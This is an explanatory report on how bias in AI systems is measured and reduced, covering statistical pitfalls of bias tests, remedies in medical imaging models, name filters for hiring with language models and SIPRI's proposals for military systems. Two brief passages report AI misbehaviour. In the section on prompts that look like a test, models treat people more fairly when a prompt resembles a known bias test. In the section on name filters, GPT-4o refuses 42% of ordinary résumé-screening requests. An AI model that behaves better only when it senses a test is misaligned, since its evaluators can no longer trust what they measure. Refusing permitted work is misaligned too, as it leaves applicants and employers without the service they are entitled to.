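### Why the minus sign matters

Some tests ignore direction and average the absolute differences, so that −0.04 and +0.04 both count as 0.04. Such a score is above zero even for an unbiased model. Suppose the model's score for each version of a case varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one sample to the next, and identity has no effect. If the scores follow a bell curve:

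average absolute difference = 2 × standard deviation ÷ √(π × samples per version)

With one sample of each version, the average is 0.113, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging five samples reduces it to about 5 points, and reaching 1 point would take about 127 samples. Signed differences don't have this problem, because positive and negative differences cancel over many cases.

Noise can also hide a real bias. If the model in this example scored one group 3 points lower on average, the average absolute difference with one sample per version would rise only from 11.3 to 11.5 points. With 1,000 cases, the signed average difference would be about 3 points, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 4.

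However, averaging signed differences can also cancel out real biases. A model that favours women as nurses and men as engineers could have an average difference of zero. A tester can calculate the signed difference for each job separately or compare absolute differences with a no-bias baseline, the score expected if identity had no effect.

The simplest baseline comes from sending the same prompt repeatedly, but it is often too low because models also react to harmless changes in wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) found that eight models gave inconsistent answers in 6.3% of cases when asked the same question three times, and in 10.5% when asked it in three equivalent wordings.

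Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without switching the gender changed 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% figure does not show that gender often alters a diagnosis.

The rewording should change about as much text as the identity edit does. Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when they reworded 5% of the text, and in 14% when they reworded 60%. They also applied a rewording baseline to DiscrimEval with two Llama models. Some raw differences were large, but none of the 14 differences by gender, race or age was clearly larger than the effect of rewording.

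This doesn't prove that the models treat everyone equally. A rewording can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline and makes real bias harder to detect. A signed test can also find a bias that hardly changes any answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average. But it changed less than 1% more answers than rewording did, because the model was usually very sure of its answer.

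### What else a name reveals

Many tests use names to signal identity, but a name suggests several traits at once. Replacing Michael Smith with Mohammed Khan changes the applicant's likely religion, ethnicity and family origin, and perhaps his likely first language. Dorothy sounds older than Chloe. If the ratings differ, the tester can't tell which association caused the difference.

Using many names for each group helps, especially if the groups' names are equally common and suggest similar ages. The tester can also compare names within a group. If ratings differ as much between two sets of Christian names as between Christian and Muslim names, religion is a poor explanation for the Christian–Muslim gap.

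Stating the attribute outright removes the ambiguity, but few real applicants begin by giving their religion. Using names also affects the results. When Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) added names to descriptions of pairs of equally qualified people in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, the share of answers that treated both people equally fell by about 6 percentage points. Many of the pairs differed in several attributes at once, such as race, gender and class, so the results can't show the effect of any single one.

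### Prompts that look like a test

A model may behave better when a prompt is obviously a test of bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting a man or a woman, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 28% of the time. The average gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

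People in different situations may need different amounts, so the fall in equal splits is not itself evidence of bias. The dollar gap is better evidence because the design balanced the situations between men and women. But the gap is an average of absolute gaps, and the more varied requests probably made the amounts noisier, so chance could explain some of its increase.

Another of Lukk's results suggests that models are especially careful about gender and race. When otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for needing money, such as a layoff or a drinking problem, the median model split the money equally only 3% of the time. The models may be more careful about gender and race because they recognised a bias test or learned from similar examples in training. They may also have applied the sensible rule that a name is no reason to give someone less money.

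When a prompt shows two people, their order can also skew the result. Bhargava and colleagues found that when six models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, all six favoured the one listed first. The main test always listed the white candidate first, which made Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear to favour white candidates. Its hiring results imply that, when it made a choice, it picked the white candidate about 85% of the time if they were listed first and about 5% of the time if they were listed second. Averaged over both orders, it leaned slightly towards the other candidate.

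### Asking each claim in both directions

Tests that ask for an opinion have a similar problem, because a model may agree with any statement in the prompt. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests the reverse of each statement. For example, one statement is that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and its reverse swaps "younger" and "older". Answers range from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

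lean towards younger workers = (score for the pro-younger claim − score for the pro-older claim) ÷ 2

A model that agrees with both claims scores (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. If the tester used only the first claim, the same model would seem biased against older workers.

Guey and colleagues tested ten models in twelve languages, collecting 30 answers per language for each claim. Nine models leaned towards older workers, seven of them by less than 0.3. Their scores ranged from −0.09 for GLM-4.7 Flash to −0.77 for Llama 4 Maverick. MiMo V2 Flash scored +0.07, which was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that all ten favoured older workers is wrong.

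Most models disagreed with both claims, but more strongly with the one favouring younger workers. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged −1.47 on that claim and −0.91 on the one favouring older workers, which gives a lean of −0.28. Guey and colleagues interpret the second set of scores as weak support for older workers, but that doesn't fit how they calculate the overall lean. By their formula, only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on balance that older workers are the better choice.

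Each model gave 720 answers, but all were about translations of the same two sentences, so another wording might change the result. The test also measured the models' opinions about older workers, not their hiring decisions. In the experiments by Bone and colleagues, post-training made models less likely to choose older applicants. An employer should therefore test a model's decisions as well as its opinions.

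### Scoring answers with another model

BiasLab produced 43,200 answers on six topics, too many for a small team to read. Researchers therefore often have another model, called a judge, classify or rate the answers, and then compare a sample of its scores with people's. Simple agreement can be misleading if most answers get the same label. Suppose two raters each label 90% of answers "equal treatment" and the rest "unequal". Even if they choose at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

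kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 91% of the answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In Bhargava and colleagues' study, one of the researchers labeled 720 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 98.8% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.98. The researcher knew the study's purpose, but the labels were fairly simple because they recorded only which candidate had received the better outcome.

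Guey and colleagues checked their judge against a second model instead, and the two agreed on 96.3% of 600 answers. Two models can make the same mistake, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with people. They also found that their scoring had recorded about 5% of all answers as neutral when the models had actually disagreed. These answers were in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French. They corrected the error, but it shows why someone should check a sample in every language.

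A judge can also be accurate overall but misjudge one model's answers. In the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues, the judge's ratings closely matched those of six people for most models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they differed by an average of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about whether the judge rated Gemini's answers as more or less encouraging than people did. The check was small, so the size of this error is uncertain.

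If a judge scores both versions of a case too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. But an error that depends on the user's identity remains. For example, a judge might rate the same blunt advice as harsher when the user is a woman. Testers can reduce this risk by removing names and pronouns from the answers before the judge reads them.

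### BBQ and more realistic tasks

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is one of the best-known tests of stereotypes in language models. Its 58,492 questions cover nine attributes, including age, gender, nationality and religion, plus two combinations of attributes. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes the three answers offered for each question as one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and "unknown". A question in this style might be: "An old man and a young man each bought a phone. Who needed help setting it up?" The right answer is "unknown". Another version would add that the young man asked the shop assistant for help, and a model that still chose the old man would be following the stereotype despite what the text says.

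*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the usual formula for questions without enough information:

bias score = share of wrong answers × (2 × share of named people who fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and correctly chooses "unknown" 950 times. In 40 of the other 50 cases, it names the person who fits the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.03, which is close to zero even though 80% of its guesses follow the stereotype. The low score is reassuring if users also let the model say that it doesn't know, but less so if they make it choose.

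Recent models do so well on BBQ that it no longer distinguishes them clearly. The six models that Bhargava and colleagues tested answered 91% to 95% of the questions correctly. On questions that gave enough information to answer, the bias score showed no clear difference between any of the 15 pairs of models. The researchers' own test used 697 decisions about matched pairs of people. It compares how often a model treats both people equally when asked who should be chosen with how often it does so when asked who probably will be chosen. This test showed clear differences between 13 of the 15 pairs of models. Models with similar BBQ scores can therefore behave differently, but the results don't show that the new test predicts discrimination in real use.

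Older evidence suggests that short tests are a poor guide to longer tasks. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every short test but in only two of nine comparisons on the writing tasks, about as often as chance would predict. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories would not have guaranteed one for English exercises. Three old models are too few to be conclusive, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM.

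Newer studies also find that a model's measured bias depends on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested seven models on seven tasks. A model will typically refuse to choose when asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar, a member of a Dalit caste, should lead a temple committee. But the models repeated stereotypes in tasks that looked less like known bias tests. In the study by Gan and colleagues, changing the task reversed which model ranked as less biased in 9 of the 28 pairs of models. A company that used a single test to pick the less biased of two models could easily pick the wrong one for its purpose.

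Testers can get a more reliable result from the same number of answers by using a mix of prompt templates. Gan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a fixed number of prompts and measured how far each result was from the score for a full set of 18 test conditions. Using one template gave an average error of 10.6 points, while drawing prompts at random from all the templates reduced it to 1.9. A bank that plans to use a model for loan applications should still test it mainly on loan applications, but with many different wordings and layouts.

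### Placeholder results in MIRAGE

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is designed to test anti-Muslim bias in more realistic conditions than the short completions of the GPT-3 study. Its 1,200 prompts have versions for Muslims, Christians, Jews, Hindus and secular people. Some ask the model to reason step by step, and others ask it to assess a loan, a job application, a refugee's claim or a social media post. These are good questions to study, but the published numbers aren't evidence about any model, because the main results table is labelled "illustrative placeholders" and the charts have a note that the results await experimental replication. Mohammad and Sheikh's slides for a July 2026 workshop include the same note.

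The numbers are also inconsistent. Step-by-step reasoning increases violent associations by 12% to 34% according to the abstract, 50% to 58% according to the text, and 47% to 75% according to the table's figures. For decisions, the gap between Muslims and others is 9 to 22 percentage points in the abstract and 7 to 27 in the text. Nothing in the abstract indicates that its precise figures are placeholders.

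Real data would not fully solve the problem, because the main score for decisions is an average absolute difference based on five samples per prompt. The paper's main text gives no baseline for an unbiased model. Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately wrote cases in which either decision would be reasonable, which increases random variation. If an unbiased model approved such loans at random half the time, it would score about 25 points, more than the largest gap in the abstract.

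## What reduces these gaps and what it costs

The right way to close a gap depends on its cause. Extra X-rays of women help a model trained on too few women, but not one that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. A new threshold can help a hospital where a disease is rarer than in the training data, but it can't make a model interpret images from an unfamiliar scanner correctly. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as the cost of new data, lower accuracy for another group, or the need to record people's age, sex or religion.

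### More examples, or more weight for the ones available

Before paying for data from a neglected group, developers can check whether their model represents that group very differently from the others. Alloula and colleagues suggest that if it doesn't, good data from any group may be just as useful.

Developers often have to take extra data from another hospital because they have already used all their own. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive-care models on 1,000 patients from one American hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured accuracy for three racial groups of patients at the first hospital. The best choice of second hospital raised a group's accuracy by 2.3% to 6.1% on average, and the worst lowered it by 3.4% to 4.1%. These extremes partly reflect luck, because each test had only 400 patients. The median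 choice raised accuracy by about 1%.

Choosing a hospital with many patients from the group did not reliably help, and neither did choosing one with similar patients. The changes in accuracy did track how far the share of patients the model flagged was from the share it should have flagged. This difference limits accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1 − |share flagged − share who have the condition|

If 10% of a group have a condition and the model flags 30%, at least 20% of its answers for that group are wrong. Extra data that brings the two shares closer can therefore help, but a hospital needs outcomes for its own patients to compare these shares.

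Reweighting, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare model, needs no new data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 32 tasks, such as predicting who has good credit, with groups defined by sex, age or race. Among people who merited a favourable decision, the share who got one rose from 60.5% to 66.1% in the worse-off groups. In the better-off groups it fell from 70.4% to 64.6%, which accounted for about half of the change in the gap.

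Ordinary training minimises average error, while worst-group training minimises the error of the group with the highest error rate. Suppose one model is wrong for 4% of a large group and 40% of a small one, and another is wrong for 6% and 15%. If the small group supplies 5% of the cases, ordinary training would lead to the first model, which has the lower average error (5.8% against 6.5%), and worst-group training would lead to the second, which has the lower error for the small group (15% against 40%).

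*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applied this method to CT scans, using eight groups that combined sex and diagnosis. For women with squamous cell cancer, the rarest combination, F1 rose from 0.46 with a standard method that concentrates on difficult cases to 0.64, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the group is so small. Dividing patients only by sex would have hidden these women among the many women with another cancer. Average F1 rose for both sexes, from 0.76 to 0.82 for women and from 0.80 to 0.81 for men.

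Worst-group training requires knowing which group each person belongs to. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a model was trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos. Its accuracy on blond men was 45% with ordinary training and 80% with worst-group training. But when only some of the photos had group labels, worst-group training did about as badly as ordinary training.

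### Wrong labels

None of these methods corrects a wrong label. In an experiment described in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. This significantly reduced the model's accuracy for that group only when the model could easily tell the groups apart. Otherwise, the model could learn what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels.

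When a group's labels are wrong, developers need better ones, for example from radiologists who reread the images or from randomly chosen welfare investigations. Both take skilled people's time. More data with the same errors would not help a group that the model treats separately, and reweighting could make things worse by giving the wrong labels more influence.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

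Suppose a screening model finds 90 of 100 cancers in men and 80 of 100 in women. Lowering the threshold for women until the model finds 90 of their cancers would close the gap, but it might cause 250 more false alarms, a net increase of 240 errors. Raising the threshold for men until the model finds only 80 of their cancers would also close the gap, and it might avoid 80 false alarms, a net reduction of 70 errors. A method that equalises the detection rates while keeping accuracy as high as possible would therefore make the second change, leaving ten more men undiagnosed without helping any women.

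*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making a model worse for the group it serves better. According to the paper, methods for closing gaps usually help one group somewhat and harm the other, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy. The paper proposes setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If a model must find at least 90% of cancers in both women and men, making it worse for men can't satisfy the rule.

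Their argument is strongest in medicine, where finding a woman's cancer doesn't harm a man. But an employer with ten interviews to offer can't give more to one group without giving fewer to another. Where places aren't limited, Chen and colleagues found that applying a correction only to the worse-off group could help that group without reducing the other's benefits. However, software that treats people differently by sex or age may be unlawful.

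A gap between groups can narrow or widen regardless of whether everyone's results get better or worse. *FairTune* (Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) trained models to estimate heart rate from light sensors and tested them on data from other devices. The table gives average errors in beats per minute before and after a remedy.

| Training device → test device | Remedy | Men's error | Women's error | Gap |
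|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband → phone | Reweighting | 20.6 → 14.1 | 17.9 → 12.8 | 2.4 → 1.3 |
| Intensive-care monitor → phone | Worst-group training | 16.2 → 36.1 | 21.1 → 37.9 | 4.9 → 2.0 |
| Phone → intensive-care monitor | Worst-group training | 24.2 → 19.0 | 25.1 → 20.9 | 0.9 → 1.9 |

The model in the third row is better for patients of both sexes than the model it replaced, while the model in the second row is useless for either sex. But someone who saw only the last column would choose the remedy in the second row and reject the one in the third.

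A remedy should also beat a carefully trained ordinary model. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared about a dozen methods on seven image collections, testing whether each narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy for any group. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably improve on an ordinary model with well-chosen training settings. A cheaper technique, training on altered copies of the images, did so more consistently. Developers can therefore try it before more complicated methods.

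### Fairness that does not transfer

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, some with ordinary training and others with five methods meant to reduce gaps or improve transfer. Several methods worked well on new images from Boston. Models with ordinary training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected models closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

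The researchers then tested the models on five other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, a small gap in Boston was a poor predictor of the gap elsewhere.

This can happen because a new hospital affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

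A model trained in California wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at about the same rate when tested there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about 3 points. A buyer who had seen only the Californian results would have had no warning of this gap.

Later studies have found similar problems. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) measured how much a chest X-ray model's error rates changed with each decade of patient age. With a method that discourages the model from using age, that change rose from 22% to 32% under the largest shift in patients' ages, close to the figure for ordinary training. The paper's own method held up better, but its developers tested it under shifts they designed.

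The three remedies tested in *FairTune* narrowed the gap between men and women in only 7 of the 18 comparisons in its results table, 6 of them on the phone data. Panchumarthi and colleagues nonetheless write that the remedies narrowed the gap consistently.

### When a model needs to know age or sex

Yang and colleagues found that, among reasonably accurate models, those whose internal representations contained the least information about age, sex or race tended to have smaller gaps at new hospitals. Accuracy matters here because removing this information can also make a model less accurate.

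Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, and age affects the risk of many diseases. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 50% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. An older patient with the shadow has a 56% chance of being ill, and a younger one has a 9% chance. If the two groups are equally large, a model that can't use age will estimate a 38% chance for both patients. Doctors who trusted it would undertreat the older patient and overtreat the younger one.

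Trying to remove signs of age from the image can do even more damage. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), researchers used one kind of network to remove traces of age and sex from X-rays before diagnosis. The gap in AUC between age groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.9, but AUC for the worst-served age group fell from 73% to 49%, no better than guessing. The paper also lists much better figures for this kind of network, so the method may not always fail. A newer network kept AUC for the worst-served group at 70% but left the age gap unchanged.

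Before removing an attribute, developers therefore have to decide whether it is a shortcut or a real cause of the disease. Yang and colleagues recommend that a model rely on an attribute as much as the attribute truly affects the disease. Judging that effect requires medical knowledge that the images alone don't provide.

### Recalibration and local models

A hospital can sometimes correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. This is called recalibration. If only 25 of 100 local patients with a predicted risk of 40% turn out to be ill, the hospital can replace 40% with 25%. If the disease looks the same as in the training data and only its base rate differs, the hospital can calculate the correction:

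new odds = old odds × (local odds of the disease ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose 20% of patients had the disease in the training data and 5% have it locally. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes about 17%.

Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients badly, because a healthier patient wrongly ranked above a sicker one stays there. If the model overestimates risk for men and underestimates it for women, a single correction can't fix both errors. Separate corrections for men and women can, but each requires enough cases from its group.

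Tan, Shen and Chen recalibrated their intensive-care models on only 200 patients. When they had added data from the worst choice of extra hospital, recalibration turned a 3.4% loss of accuracy into a 1.2% gain for the largest group, but increased the loss for the smallest group from 3.4% to 13.0%. They report that combining well-chosen data with recalibration generally works best and also improves the worst outcomes, but their figures support the claim about worst outcomes only for the largest group.

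Where recalibration isn't enough, a hospital can retrain the model on data from its own patients. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that many models don't need to work everywhere because they depend partly on how a hospital operates. Youssef and colleagues give the same reason. If journals insist on models that work everywhere, researchers may abandon a good local model or settle for one that is mediocre at every site. Shah wants developers to share the steps for training and testing a model, which he calls "recipes", so that each hospital can build its own.

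Shah makes an exception for models based only on biology, which should work for everyone. The exception is hard to apply to X-rays, which also depend on the scanner. Local training also suits large hospitals better than small ones. A clinic with 30 elderly patients a year can't train a reliable model for them, and may do better with a model from elsewhere that it has tested and recalibrated.

### Instructions and name filters for language models

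An employer can't retrain a closed language model, so it has to work with any bias that remains after post-training, including over-correction. The employer can change the instructions or the information the model receives. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested both approaches on their Japanese résumés, on which women had scored 0.16 points higher than men.

The researchers told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap was still 0.14 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 0.07 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no significant preference before, significantly favoured women after the instruction. They tested only one wording, so another might work better.

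The other remedy was a privacy filter, a separate program that replaces names with a placeholder before the hiring model reads the résumé. It found every name and removed nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the first name and became identical without it. Real résumés contain other clues to gender. The standard Japanese format, for instance, includes a photograph, which a name filter would not remove.

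The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o, which had favoured women the most, to refuse 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute this to a conflict with the model's own safety filter. They left GPT-4o out of the filter results because the refusals were unlikely to be random. Employers should test the filter and the model together, because they could lose applicants for reasons unrelated to their work if they didn't notice such refusals.

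### SIPRI's measures for military systems

Armed forces can use some of the same remedies, but they can't collect labelled examples of every future enemy and civilian population. SIPRI therefore proposes limits on what a system may do, as well as better data and testing.

One recommendation is to look for bias before an army buys a system. Buyers would check whether the training data match the intended place of use, including local minorities, family structures and dialects, and whether the system's outputs differ between groups. They could do this during the legal review of a new weapon. Operators would also learn what the data contained, how people labelled them and how the system performed in tests.

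Companies may refuse to reveal this information. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI doesn't know whether other governments agree. Developers may not know where an army will use their system, especially if they build it on a general-purpose foundation model. Collecting detailed local data can also require more surveillance of the people it is meant to protect.

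SIPRI emphasises limits on the use of autonomous weapons. Most of the experts it consulted opposed using them in populated areas. Most also wanted to restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as arms depots, which would rule out attacks on people and ordinary houses. These limits would keep the software away from decisions that depend on interpreting behaviour, where cultural bias is most likely to cause harm, but would not make it more accurate. The military drawback is that an army could not use the weapons against fighters in a city.

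For decision support systems, SIPRI calls for several layers of verification, with staff comparing each recommendation with other sources. This works only if the other sources don't contain the same error. If 20 of 100 recommended targets are wrong and an independent check catches 70% of the mistakes, six wrong targets remain. If the check relies on the same phone data that caused the mistakes, it may catch almost none of the 20.

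Verification also takes time. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. SIPRI insists that a system's speed must not prevent proper checks, so an army without enough staff would have to consider fewer targets.

SIPRI also recommends training personnel to recognise bias and including people from different backgrounds, as well as gender and cultural advisers, in development teams. It acknowledges that looking for bias may overburden operators in fast-moving combat. It gives no figures for how much any of these steps reduces mistakes.
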